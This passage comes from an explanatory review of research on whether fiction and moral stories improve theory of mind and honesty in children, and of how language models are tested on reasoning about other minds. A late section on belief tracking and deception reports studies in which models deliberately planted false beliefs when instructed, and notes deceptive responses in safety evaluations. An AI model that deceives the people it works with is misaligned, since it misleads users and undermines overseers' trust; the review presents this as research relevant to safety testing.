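Other studies combine so many activities that they provide little evidence about the effect of stories. *Impact of Teacher's Mental State Talk on Young Children's Theory of Mind* (Wu, Liu and Lin, 2021) tested a 12-week programme in which teachers talked about mental states during storytelling, casual conversations and role-play. The children's theory of mind scores rose significantly, while those of a control group with no programme did not. But the study was not randomised, and any of the three activities could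 have produced the gain.

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of social cognition training success* pools 12 randomised trials of theory of mind training in general, with 875 participants who were either children or adults over 60. The average effect was 3.40 standard deviations, which would put the average trained person above more than 99.9% of untrained people. That is hard to believe of any short course. Results also varied enormously between trials, and 98% of that variation reflected real differences rather than chance. The analysis supports the claim that training can raise scores on theory of mind tests, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much. Higher scores don't guarantee better behaviour either, since theory of mind training has also led honest children to lie.

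### A few pages of literary fiction

Adults can pass the Sally-Anne task, so researchers need harder tests to see whether fiction improves adults' theory of mind. In 2013, *Science* published five experiments by Kidd and Castano under the title *Reading literary fiction improves theory of mind*. Participants read a short text and then took tests that included Reading the Mind in the Eyes, which involves matching eyes to words and is also common in observational studies of adults. People who had read literary fiction did better than people who had read non-fiction, popular fiction or nothing.

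Kidd and Castano proposed that literary authors write complicated characters and reveal only part of their inner lives, so readers have to infer the rest, and that popular fiction concentrates more on plot. Their explanation resembles the most natural reading of Peskin and Astington's result, that working out a character's thoughts is better practice than being told them. But *Fiction reading has a small positive impact on social cognition* (Dodell-Feder and Tamir, 2018) points out that the boundary between literary and popular fiction is unclear.

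Several teams failed to get the same result. Panero and colleagues (2016) had 342 people read fiction and found no benefit. Their fiction group tied for the largest among the experiments that Wimmer and colleagues later pooled. Samur, Tops and Koole (2018) ran four replication experiments and also found no benefit. A 2018 project that repeated social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* failed to reproduce the effect too.

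Kidd and Castano replied to Panero and colleagues in 2017, arguing that departures from their original method had caused the failure. Panero and colleagues answered that they still saw no evidence that literary fiction provides a unique immediate benefit. In 2019, Kidd and Castano published three preregistered replications of their own, with plans recorded in advance. Chang (2026), in *Empathy and perspective-taking in literary fiction*, lists their samples as 478, 381 and 432 people and describes the effects as small and inconsistent. The original experiments had between 69 and 356 people.

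Even a reliable gain on the eyes test would show less than the title of the *Science* paper claims. Participants don't have to work out what anyone believes, wants or will do next. Wimmer and colleagues classify the test as a measure of emotion recognition, which they treat as part of empathy rather than theory of mind. A reader could get better at choosing between "worried" and "annoyed" without getting better at tracking who knows where the chocolate is.

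The choice of control group matters too. In *Fact or fiction?*, Chlebuch and colleagues gave people literary fiction, true stories, non-fiction without a story, or nothing to read. The two studies had 268 and 362 participants, who took the eyes test and a written test of more complex social reasoning. People who read anything did better than people who read nothing, but the kind of text had no consistent effect. Researchers who compare fiction only with no reading may therefore attribute to fiction a benefit that any reading would give.

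### How large the average effect is

Dodell-Feder and Tamir pooled 14 studies that compared reading fiction with reading non-fiction or nothing. Fiction readers scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on tests of social cognition, which included theory of mind, empathy and helpful behaviour. Wimmer and colleagues later pooled 70 experiments and found almost the same effect on theory of mind. In a more recent analysis, Chang found a larger effect.

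| Analysis | What it compares | Effect in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodell-Feder and Tamir | All social outcomes | 0.15 | 0.02 to 0.29 |
| Dodell-Feder and Tamir | Eyes test only | 0.13 | −0.02 to 0.28 |
| Wimmer and colleagues | Theory of mind | 0.15 | 0.03 to 0.27 |
| Wimmer and colleagues | All cognitive outcomes, fiction against non-fiction | 0.10 | 0.02 to 0.18 |
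| Wimmer and colleagues | All cognitive outcomes, unpublished studies | 0.04 | −0.11 to 0.18 |
| Chang | Theory of mind and cognitive empathy | 0.27 | 0.10 to 0.44 |

An effect of 0.15 is very small for any one person, equal to about two points on a scale like that of an IQ test. A randomly chosen fiction reader would do better than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if fiction had no effect. An experiment would need 1,102 people to have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference, according to Dodell-Feder and Tamir. Most experiments on fiction are much smaller, so some of the failed replications could have missed a real effect of this size.

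But the average might also be too high. In Dodell-Feder and Tamir's analysis, the result lost statistical significance when any one of four studies was removed. In the analysis by Wimmer and colleagues, published experiments showed an average effect of 0.18 and unpublished ones almost none, as one would expect if researchers tend not to publish disappointing results. However, that gap just missed statistical significance, and other checks for publication bias were inconclusive.

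Chang's estimate is newer than the one from Wimmer and colleagues but less reliable, because it draws on far fewer studies, includes only work from peer-reviewed journals, and was not preregistered. Chang also notes that the weak or absent effects tend to come from recent large or preregistered replications. The figures from Wimmer and colleagues suggest very little or no benefit when the control group also has something to read.

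### Whether reading or listening is enough

A single short story isn't much practice at understanding other people. Wimmer and colleagues suggest that it may only prime readers, making them briefly more inclined to think about minds. If reading worked by practice, longer texts should help more. They found no sign of this, but most of the texts had between 1,500 and 6,000 words, which is too narrow a range for a good test. Dodell-Feder and Tamir note that some of the largest effects in their analysis came from one experiment in which people read an entire book.

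In *The Impact of Fiction Reading on Social Outcomes*, Dodell-Feder, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested a much larger amount of reading. They assigned young adults to read fiction, to read non-fiction on topics such as natural science, or to avoid reading for pleasure. Both reading groups were asked to read for 45 minutes a day, five days a week, for four weeks, a total of 15 hours. Among the 210 people with complete results, the fiction readers did no better than either of the other groups on theory of mind, empathy or social functioning, which included loneliness and the size of people's social networks.

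The only significant difference between the groups was that non-fiction readers scored higher on empathy than people who avoided reading. No theory about fiction predicts this, and it may be due to chance. The study was too small to rule out an effect of 0.15, but it should have detected a large effect of 15 hours of novel reading on young adults. It leaves open whether years of reading would help, or whether fiction does more for children who are still acquiring theory of mind.

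For children, the evidence favours talking about the characters. *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction* suggests this is because a child who discusses a story has to compare the characters' views with the adult's and their own. That would fit the finding in *Mind what mother says* that mothers' explanations of thoughts, rather than mere mentions of them, were associated with better scores.

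The gap between 0.79 for the school programme and 0.15 for adult readers exaggerates the advantage of talk. The participants differed in age and took different tests, and the children, who spent four sessions discussing mental states, had practised something close to what they were tested on. The adult figures also come almost entirely from people reading on their own. Wimmer and colleagues excluded a study because it combined fiction with group discussion.

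These experiments don't show that listening to stories does nothing for a child, because Peskin and Astington's control group heard stories, and so did the children in Milan who played with jigsaws. To measure the effect of listening, researchers would need another group that spent the same time with the same adult but heard no stories.

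## Experiments on whether stories make children honest or generous

Adults often tell children stories to improve their behaviour rather than their understanding of other people. Social learning theory suggests this can work, because people learn how to behave partly by watching what others do and what happens to them afterwards, and a character in a story can take the place of a real person. To test this, psychologists tempt children to break a rule, read them a story, and see whether they confess.

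### George Washington and Pinocchio

In *Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children?* (2014), Lee, Talwar and colleagues played a guessing game with 268 Canadian children aged three to seven. Each child sat with their back to a table and guessed which toy was on it from the sound it made, such as a quack for a duck. The experimenter then put out a toy whose sound gave no clue, said she had to fetch a storybook from her car, and told the child not to peek. Hidden cameras recorded 198 of the children, about three in four, peeking during the minute she was away.

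When she came back, she covered the toy and read the child one of four stories:

- *The Tortoise and the Hare*, which has nothing to do with lying, was the control story.
- In *Pinocchio*, a puppet's nose grows every time he lies.
- In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, a shepherd boy lies so often that nobody believes him when a wolf really comes, and it eats him and his sheep.
- In *George Washington and the Cherry Tree*, George admits to his father that he cut down the tree, and his father praises his honesty.

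The experimenter asked all the children to tell the truth. She also asked those who had heard a moral story to be like George, or not to be like Pinocchio or the shepherd boy. Then she asked whether they had peeked.

Lee and colleagues expected all three moral stories to work, but only the cherry-tree story made children significantly more honest. Sai, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Stories Can Promote Honesty in Chinese Young Children*, put the confession rate at about 50% after that story and 30% after the control story. Lee and colleagues write that children who heard the cherry-tree story were more than three times less likely to lie, but this is an odds ratio. They also report that lying fell by only about 18%, and they call the effect modest.

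They then read 60 other children the cherry-tree story with a new ending, in which George lies and his father finds out, takes away his axe, and says he is very disappointed. These children were not significantly more honest than those who heard the control story. Lee and colleagues conclude that praising honesty may work better than warning children about lying.

The follow-up doesn't isolate the effect of praise, though, because it changed both George's behaviour and his father's response. Children who heard the original may have been copying George's confession rather than responding to the praise. A story in which George confesses and his father says nothing would help to separate these explanations. Lee and colleagues also compared each version with the control story but not with the other version. They describe the procedure as otherwise identical, which, taken literally, means that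 the experimenter asked children in the follow-up to be like George even though he had lied.

Warnings might plausibly fail because the children had already peeked when they heard the story. A child who hears about a punished liar learns that lying is risky, but not that confessing is safe. Butean (2020), in *Deception and attitudes toward deception*, asked Romanian preschoolers what a mother would do if a child confessed to accidentally dropping a glass of water on the carpet. Three quarters expected a bad reaction, usually punishment. But their expectations were not related to whether they themselves lied about peeking, which counts against this explanation.

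### The same game in other countries

Talwar and colleagues ran two more Canadian studies, published in 2016 and 2018. Sai and colleagues report that, once again, stories in which honesty turns out well made children more truthful, this time about something another person had done wrong.

In their own experiment, Sai and colleagues tested 108 Chinese children aged five and six with stories from Chinese tradition. In one, a boy confesses to picking flowers and his uncle praises him. In another, a boy falsely claims to have found a way to peel walnuts and his father punishes him. Of the 36 children in each group, 13 confessed after the flower story, five after the walnut story, and three after a story about sword practice. The difference between the flower and walnut stories was statistically significant, which supports the comparison that Lee and colleagues didn't report. But these results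 depend on the answers of a few children.

Liang, Wang and Zhou (2025), in *The Influence of Different Types of Moral Stories on Honest Behaviour*, tested older Chinese children, aged 7 to 11. The original cherry-tree story was effective at promoting honesty overall, though not among the 11-year-olds, nearly all of whom were honest anyway. Liang and colleagues counted children who had never peeked as honest, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with those from studies that counted only confessions.

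One experiment had nearly the opposite result. *Do Stories About Lying and Honesty Reduce Lie-Telling Behaviors in Children?* (Aydin, 2024) tested 176 children aged four and five. Three groups each heard a different moral story, before the temptation rather than after it, and a control group heard no story. Only *Pinocchio* reduced lying significantly.

| Study | Children | Honest without a moral story | Honest after a story that rewards honesty | Honest after a story that punishes lying |
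|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Canada, aged 3–7 | About 30% | About 50% | Not significantly more than control |
| Sai and colleagues | China, aged 5–6 | 8% | 36% | 14% |
| Liang and colleagues | China, aged 7–11 | 43% | 79% | 60% (altered cherry-tree story) |
| Aydin | Turkey, aged 4–5 | 38% | 50% | 72% (*Pinocchio*), 56% (*The Boy Who Cried Wolf*) |

Aydin suggests that young children pay attention to visible consequences such as a growing nose, and that Turkish children know *Pinocchio* especially well. Timing may also matter, because a child who hears a warning before the temptation can still decide not to peek. Aydin classified all 176 children as either truthful or lying, apparently including any who never peeked. *Pinocchio* may therefore have reduced peeking rather than lying.

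It's too early to conclude that stories about punished liars have no effect on honesty. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, children who heard the altered cherry-tree story were honest 17 percentage points more often than the control group. The difference was not statistically significant, but it was about as large as the effect Lee and colleagues reported for the original story.

In Romania, Butean read 296 children aged three to six either a control story or the cherry-tree story, in its original or altered version, with a prince in place of George. About half of the children who peeked then lied, and which story they heard made no significant difference. Yet when Butean asked about the spilled-water example, 86% of the children said the child in it would tell their mother. Children can know what an honest person would do without doing it themselves, so asking them what is right would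 be a poor test of whether a story has made them honest.

### Stories with an adult's encouragement

The experimenter in the Canadian study had asked children to be like George, so her request may have influenced them as much as the story did. Ding, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *An assessment of when moral stories promote children's honesty*, tested this with 383 children aged three to six. Stories in which honesty was rewarded made children more honest only when the experimenter encouraged them to be like the main character.

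Sai and colleagues gave no such encouragement, and their story still worked. In a second experiment, they told children that the experimenter would be happy if they told the truth. Among children who had peeked, five of the 35 who heard only this appeal confessed, compared with 13 of the 35 who also heard the story about the flowers. This suggests that the story had an effect beyond that of the appeal, although the children who heard it also spent longer with the experimenter.

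The disagreement matters for language models because a model is pretrained on the story about George without anyone asking it to be like him. If children need an adult to connect the story to their own behaviour, the text alone may have little effect on how a model behaves.

The cherry-tree story also closely resembles the test. George does something wrong, an adult asks about it, and he confesses, which is what the child has to do a few minutes later. A child could learn to confess in this situation without becoming more truthful in others. The studies by Talwar and colleagues test honesty slightly more broadly, since the children had to report someone else's misdeed. A story about a broken rule might still have no effect on a child who could win a prize by lying.

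A child's confession minutes after a story doesn't show that the child will stay honest. Sauter and colleagues (2020) read children a moral story, told them that honesty would bring rewards later, and watched whether they stopped cheating on a simple task. Honesty rose briefly and then fell again, according to Behaviorist Book Club's *Temporary, inconsistent, and null effects of a moral story and instruction*.

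### Sharing after stories about people and animals

Many children's stories use animals that talk, wear clothes and go to school. Larsen, Lee and Ganea (2018) tested whether children learn as much about sharing from these animals as from human characters. They divided 96 children aged four to six into three groups, according to Education Week (2017), which covered the study when it first appeared online. One group heard a story about sharing that had human characters, another heard the same story with human-like animals, and the third heard a book about seeds.

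Before hearing a story, each child received ten stickers and could give some to another child. After it, they got ten more and could share again. The children who heard a story about humans gave more the second time, while those who heard one about animals or seeds gave less.

Giving also fell in the group that heard about seeds, so the drop after the animal story doesn't mean that the story made children selfish. Pacific Standard's *Anthropomorphized Animals Fail to Teach Altruism* attributes the drop to a reluctance to give a second time, which only the story about humans seems to have overcome.

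To apply a story to their own life, a child has to notice that the character's situation is like theirs, which may be harder if the character is a raccoon or a bear. Consistent with this, the University of Toronto's *Choosing Dora over Franklin* reports that children in the animal group who saw the characters as more human-like shared more. But these children may also differ in other ways that affect sharing, such as age or language ability. Larsen recommends that parents ask children to explain parts of a story and help them see how it relates to their own lives.

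The design also lacked a story about humans that was unrelated to sharing, so it can't show whether the human characters would have increased giving without the lesson. *The Animals in Moral Tales* (2022) can separate the effects of the characters and the lesson because it used four versions of a book, pairing animal or human characters with a theme of either sharing or being busy.

Other evidence suggests that making a story relatable isn't always enough to make children share. In *Can Reading Personalized Storybooks to Children Increase Their Prosocial Behavior?*, Kruse, Faller and Read (2020) compared a personalised book about sharing with an ordinary book about sharing and a control book. Children who heard the personalised version did not share more than the others. Children retold both sharing stories in more detail than the control story, so they may have taken in the plot without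 acting on its moral.

One result from an experiment on honesty in Singapore conflicts with the idea that moral stories need human characters. Ding and colleagues (2023) found that moral stories with human-like animals affected three- and four-year-olds but not five- and six-year-olds, according to the National University of Singapore's *Tails of truth* (2025). Sai and colleagues argue that the older children's result is unreliable because many in the control group confessed anyway, which left little room for improvement.

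### Teaching honest three-year-olds to lie

Children tend to lie more as they grow up. Sai and colleagues cite research in which about 35% of three-year-olds lied to hide that they had broken a rule, compared with about 90% of five-year-olds. Theory of mind improves over the same years, which might be part of the reason.

*Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015), by Xiao Pan Ding and colleagues, tested this with children in China who didn't yet lie. Each child hid a candy under one of two cups while the experimenter closed her eyes. She then asked where it was and chose the cup the child pointed to. If she found the candy, she kept it, so the child could win only by misleading her. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*, the researchers selected 42 children, aged about three, who told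 the truth in all ten rounds.

The researchers randomly assigned these children to six sessions of either theory of mind training or tasks about quantities. The training included false-belief tasks with misleading containers, such as a pencil box that held something else. Afterwards, the children who had theory of mind training lied in about six of the ten rounds, while the control group lied in fewer than two, according to South Carolina Public Radio's *Is Your 4-Year-Old A Liar?* (2015). The groups still differed more than a month later.

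The children had wanted the candy from the start, so the training probably taught them how to get it rather than giving them a new motive. Before the training, they may have wanted the candy as Anne wanted the sandwich, but without understanding other people as she understood Sally. Their earlier honesty was weak evidence of an honest disposition, because it disappeared once they understood how to deceive.

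However, lying was the only way to win this game, so it was more like bluffing at cards than lying to a parent. The sample was small, and the training used false-belief tasks rather than fiction.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) used stories in *Advanced theory of mind and children’s prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*. They gave children aged nine and ten a disappointing gift and selected 66 who didn't tell a polite lie about it. Once a week for four weeks, half of these 66 read and discussed stories about misunderstandings, persuasion, bluffing and jokes, and wrote similar stories of their own. The researchers left out a story about a white lie because children might simply have copied it. The control group read and discussed stories about physical events.

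Two weeks later, the children who had discussed minds were better at theory of mind and more likely to tell the giver a kind lie. Both effects had faded after six months. In this case, a better understanding of others made children less truthful but more considerate, so studies need to measure honesty and cooperation separately.

Understanding minds can help children spot lies and protect themselves from deception, as well as tell lies of their own. *Theory-of-mind training improves children’s resistance to being lured away by strangers* (2026) uses similar training to teach children to be wary of people with bad intentions.

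It is less clear how much theory of mind affects everyday lying. Gao and colleagues cite a 2021 meta-analysis by Lee and Imuta in which children with better theory of mind lied slightly more. The correlation was about as strong for lies meant to help others as for antisocial lies.

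## Tests of how well language models reason about other minds

To find out whether stories improve a language model's theory of mind, researchers need a way to measure it. They first used the tests that psychologists give to children, but have since found many ways for a model to pass them without working out what anyone believes.

### Small changes that broke older models

In a 2024 study, Michal Kosinski gave 11 language models false-belief tasks. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks to guard against memorised answers. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. Kosinski concluded, in Hu and colleagues' summary, that either theory of mind had emerged in language models or the classic tasks don't measure it.

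In 2023, Tomer Ullman had already replied to an early version of this work by making small changes to the tasks. In one altered task, the bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" is transparent, so anyone can see the popcorn inside. GPT-3.5 still predicted that a person who read the label would believe the bag was full of chocolate. Ullman argued that failures like this should count for more than a high average score. In a later experiment, people also did worse on the altered tasks, but still significantly better than the models of the time.

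Newer models no longer show most of these failures. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train "reasoning models", which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek's R1, Grok 3 mini, and Claude with its reasoning switched on and off. All of them scored nearly perfectly on Sally-Anne tasks and on stories about lies, jokes and misunderstandings.

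De Haan and colleagues also wrote new items based on Ullman's alterations, since the originals might be in the training data. Claude did better on these with its reasoning on. In one item, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes". With its reasoning off, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, then corrected itself when asked why. The researchers conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already find, but doesn't give them a new ability.

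Nearly every model still failed on two kinds of altered story, those with a transparent container and those with an object placed *on* something instead of in it. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves the flower to a suitcase while Adu is out. It is in plain view when he comes back. In its reasoning, Claude classified this as a "classic false belief task" and predicted that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suspect that these items require a reader to picture the scene. A simpler explanation is that Claude recognised the format and gave the usual answer. With only 14 altered items, the test can't show how common such mistakes are.

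### People and models on the same questions

Children learn about minds from language, but also from faces, games and quarrels. A model trained only on text could help show how much can be learned from language alone. If it answers theory of mind questions exactly as people do, exposure to language could in principle be enough to explain human performance.

*Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory* (Jones, Trott and Bergen, 2024) introduced a set of six tests called EPITOME. One test used false-belief stories, and another asked about beliefs nested up to seven levels deep. A third asked about the feelings of a couple who break up in Ernest Hemingway's *The End of Something*, where readers have to infer those feelings from what the characters do. The other three concerned people who don't mean what they say literally, or whose meaning depends on what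 they know. For example, "It's cold in here" is less likely to be a request for heating if the speaker knows the heater is broken.

People and models got the same items with the same instructions. For the false-belief test, 1,156 people each completed one story. Jones and colleagues excluded 513 for misremembering where the object had been, along with a few others, so the models were compared only with the 613 people who had paid attention. Those people answered 83% of the false-belief questions correctly.

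Besides comparing scores, the researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each possible location in each story, and used these probabilities to predict people's answers. They then checked whether the prediction improved when they also included whether the character had seen the object move. An improvement would mean that people were responding to the character's knowledge in a way that the model's probabilities didn't capture.

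The main model Jones and colleagues tested was a version of GPT-3 that had not had reinforcement learning from human feedback, which would have taught it from something other than text. They also describe this version as fine-tuned to follow instructions, so the study was not quite a pure test of language exposure. GPT-3 matched people on several tests but made systematic errors on others, especially when it had to use what a speaker knew to work out what the speaker meant. The researchers concluded that human-level theory of mind may require more than the statistics of language.

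GPT-3 is now far out of date, so its errors show little about current models, but researchers are still studying the question. In 2026, Trott and colleagues compared people with 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download. According to *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), larger models were more sensitive to what characters knew, but language statistics didn't fully explain how that knowledge affected people's answers.

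### What models learn from the word "thinks"

In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) used EPITOME's false-belief stories to test 17 open-weight models. Each of the 12 basic stories has 16 versions. In some versions, the main character is away when the object moves and so has a false belief about where it is. In others, the character watches it move and has a true belief. The final sentence also varies, with the character either "thinks the book is in the …" or "goes to get the book from the …".

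A model that understands the story should do well on all of these. The table shows how often OLMo 2, an earlier relative of Olmo 3, gave the right location at the end of pretraining. Each column is a different model size, in billions of adjustable numbers.

| Character's belief | Final sentence | 1 | 7 | 13 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | "goes to get" | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| False | "thinks" | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
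| True | "goes to get" | 77% | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| True | "thinks" | 75% | 69% | 19% | 35% |

The largest model looks excellent when tested only on false beliefs. But when the character has watched the object move and the sentence contains "thinks", the model usually gives the old location, which is wrong.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues offer an explanation based on how people use the verb "thinks". Someone who is sure that Bo went to the store would say "Alex knows that Bo went", and would tend to use "Alex thinks" only when Alex might be wrong. A model could learn from this that "thinks" signals a mistake. To test the idea, they measured how the internal state of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model differed between "thinks" and "goes to get" sentences. Adding this difference to the model's state while it processed "goes to get" stories improved its answers about false beliefs and worsened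 its answers about true ones.

A language model trained on stories full of mental-state language might get better at false-belief tasks just by learning that characters who "think" something are usually wrong. Any test of whether such stories teach theory of mind therefore needs true-belief stories as well.

Reasoning training made the problem worse in this study, which seems to contradict de Haan and colleagues. But Kouwenhoven and colleagues directly measured the probability that the models assigned to each location, so the reasoning models could not write out their reasoning first.

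### Stories that no model has read

Another way to stop models from relying on memorised answers is to generate new stories by computer. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025) describes a program that moves characters at random between connected rooms, where they see only what happens in the room they are in. GPT-4 and R1 always got the classic Sally-Anne story right, but on random stories of the same length, GPT-4's accuracy fell to 75% and R1's to 87%. Twelve students averaged 96% on stories from the program.

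The researchers also asked two versions of the same question about stories with 100 events. One was of the form "Where does Bob think Charlie thinks Alice is?" The other asked where Alice went when Bob and Charlie were in the room with her, which has the same answer but doesn't mention beliefs. Most models did better on the second version. On the first, GPT-5.4 was only nine percentage points ahead of GPT-4. But the second version also specifies which event to look for, so the gap between the two versions may partly reflect the difficulty of searching a long story.

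Questions about beliefs within beliefs can be easier than they look. In *Beyond Belief Nesting*, You, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" If all four watched the cake's last move together, the answer is where the cake went. The researchers counted how many separate events a reader needs to settle each layer of belief. In Hi-ToM, an older test, only 2.5% of four-layer questions needed four events, and for 85% of four-layer questions, the right answer was also the answer to a simpler question about fewer people's beliefs or about where the object really was.

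You et al. then wrote a test in which each layer of belief depends on a different event. Without written reasoning, GPT-6 Sol correctly answered 92% of the questions about one person's belief, but only 32.5% of those with four layers. Across four models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the average fell from 73.5% to 20%. With reasoning switched on, the average at four layers was 60.5%.

People found these questions even harder. In a small pilot study, they answered 6.7% of the four-layer questions correctly, compared with 41.7% when a shortcut was available. The comparison favours the models, because people couldn't reread the stories while a model can look back at every word. But the people's results do show that failing at four layers isn't a sign of lacking ordinary theory of mind, since following an everyday plot rarely takes more than two or three layers.

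### Stating a belief and using it

A model may correctly identify what someone believes but fail to use that belief. Suppose Ruth's milk has gone sour, but she hasn't opened the carton. A model might answer that Ruth doesn't know the milk is sour, yet predict that she will throw it away. The SimpleToM benchmark tests for this with separate questions about what a character knows, what they will do, and whether their behaviour is reasonable.

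In *Jev-ToM*, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.6 Luna scored 85.1% on BigToM, a theory of mind test, but only 49.7% on part of another, SimpleToM, where guessing between the two options would give about 50%. These scores are weak evidence of what the model can do, because the much older GPT-3.5 slightly outscored it across the study's nine tests. That suggests something in the set-up held the newer model back, possibly the requirement to reply with only the label of an option.

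Games are a more direct test, because a model has to act on what another player knows. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, had two copies of a model try to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. Each copy played someone with a particular profession. If one is a chef and the other a gardener, for instance, the list might be "knife", "spade", "basil" and "house". The best choice depends on who knows what:

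- If both players know both professions, they should choose "basil", which suits both.
- If the chef knows about the gardener but the gardener doesn't know about the chef, they should choose "spade".
- If neither knows the other's profession, they should choose "house", which has nothing to do with either.

Gemini 3.1 Pro coordinated nearly every time in the first two situations, but struggled in the third unless it was prompted to consider what the other player knew. Most of the other 13 models did poorly in the second and third. They often acted as if the other player also had their private information, which is the mistake young children make about Sally. However, most of these models were small, and there were only ten scenarios.

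Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, used two games in which players try to outguess an opponent over many rounds. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did in the first game, where an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. It outperformed people in the second, a version of rock-paper-scissors, by adapting to opponents of varying sophistication.

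But a model can do well in a game without predicting its opponent accurately. When the researchers had Gemini 2.0 Flash predict the employer's move before each choice, its payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4, even though its predictions were worse than chance.

### The right answer for the wrong reason

Hu and colleagues use multiplication to illustrate their distinction between matching people's answers and matching how people compute them. A program could store the answers to many multiplication problems and, whenever it got a new one wrong, store the correct answer to that too. Its score would keep rising without it ever learning to multiply.

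When researchers test a commercial model through its developer's website, the developer may train later versions on the questions that earlier ones failed, and nobody outside the company can check whether this has happened. Hu and colleagues call this "training away" and recommend testing open models that don't change after release.

The wording of a test can also give away the answer. In one story, a hard drive contains audio files, "yet, confusingly," it is labelled "video files". Before learning what any character knows, a reader may already expect someone to be confused. A model could also use ordinary knowledge about objects. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model might answer "kitchen" because forks are usually kept there.

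Tests can underestimate theory of mind too. A model that fails the transparent-bag story may understand beliefs but fail to connect transparency with seeing. Details added to make the story clearer can also mislead. Readers told that Sam can't smell or taste what is in the bag, for example, may assume that she has to rely on the label. The two alterations that the reasoning models still failed both depend on what a character can see, so those failures may not show a misunderstanding of beliefs either.

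Hu and colleagues favour benchmarks that change the situation but keep the principle the same. In one, a model is trained on scenes in which a character saves effort by crossing a bridge over a pit, and tested on scenes in which the character goes through a hole in a barrier. Memorised answers would be little help with the test scenes.

### Evidence from inside models

Researchers can also look for theory of mind in a model's internal states. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues gave false-belief stories to two fairly small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, probes like those in Laubrock's study could detect both what the main character believed and what was actually true. The models therefore distinguished the two internally, though they may not have used this information in their answers.

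You and colleagues blocked two open-weight models' access to one paragraph at a time to test which information the models used. When a model had answered a nested question correctly, hiding the paragraph with the event that settled the answer cut the answer's probability by a factor of more than 160,000. When it had wrongly given the answer to a simpler question, hiding the paragraph that supported that answer usually had the largest effect. The models used the relevant kind of evidence but often tracked the beliefs of one fewer person than the question required.

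In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) asked whether models use the same mechanisms for theory of mind and for pragmatic language, such as irony and indirect requests, whose meaning depends on context. Across 48 models, the correlation between the two abilities was 0.68. Models that are better at one task tend to be better at others, which could explain some of the correlation, but a model's theory of mind score predicted its pragmatic score better than its general language score did.

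The researchers then looked in 20 models for the parts that responded differently to stories about mental states than to control stories, such as one about an out-of-date bus schedule. Disabling these parts, which made up at most 1% of each model, lowered scores on both theory of mind and pragmatic tests. The scores fell slightly more than when the researchers disabled an equal number of parts that responded almost identically to both kinds of story. General language scores did not fall reliably.

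Tsvilodub and colleagues call this "suggestive" evidence of shared machinery, which seems right. They had also predicted that disabling these parts would hurt pragmatic language more than general language, but the difference was too uncertain to confirm this. Stories about what speakers intend didn't produce the expected effect either, though they should have been especially good at locating the shared parts.

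In selected models, the same treatment also damaged entity tracking, the ability to follow objects as they change. The shared mechanism may therefore be partly a general one for keeping track of information, which a model could have learned from recipes or computer code as well as from novels.

### Belief tracking and deception

False-belief training led some honest children to lie, so language models that track beliefs better might also deceive more. Aoshima and Akiyama (2025) argue in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* that developers should measure theory of mind as part of safety testing, partly because models have responded deceptively in some evaluations.

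*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest recent evidence. It reversed the Sally-Anne task by telling six models what each character should end up believing and letting the models move objects and send characters in and out of rooms. For example, a model could give Sally a false belief about where her sandwich is by sending her out and then moving it. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only model to do better than people, though its performance varied more across settings.

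All the models were better at creating true beliefs than false ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success with a false belief were about a sixth of those with a true one. Creating a false belief is harder because the model has to hide something as well as show something, and people found this harder too. The gap is therefore weak evidence that models are reluctant to deceive, although Slater and colleagues call it a positive signal for alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend.

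The experiment shows that some models can plan a deception when told to. It doesn't show whether they would choose to deceive, or whether models with better theory of mind would do so more often. To find out, researchers would need to test models that differ in theory of mind, giving each the same reason to lie and the same freedom to be honest, as the candy game did with children.

### Where a high score comes from

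None of these scores shows which texts produced it. A large model is typically trained on novels, internet forum arguments, and psychology papers that explain the Sally-Anne task, and then goes through post-training, which can change its answers again. GPT-4 and GPT-6 Sol differ in nearly all these respects, so the gap between their scores can't show what fiction contributed.

Because OLMo 2 is an open model, Kouwenhoven and colleagues could search its training text and confirm that their 192 test stories weren't in it. They also tested the model at intervals during pretraining. It mastered grammar very early but took far longer to do better than chance on false-belief questions. These results show when the ability appeared but not which texts were responsible, since the model was trained on every kind of text throughout. The training data could also have included many other stories in the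 Sally-Anne format.

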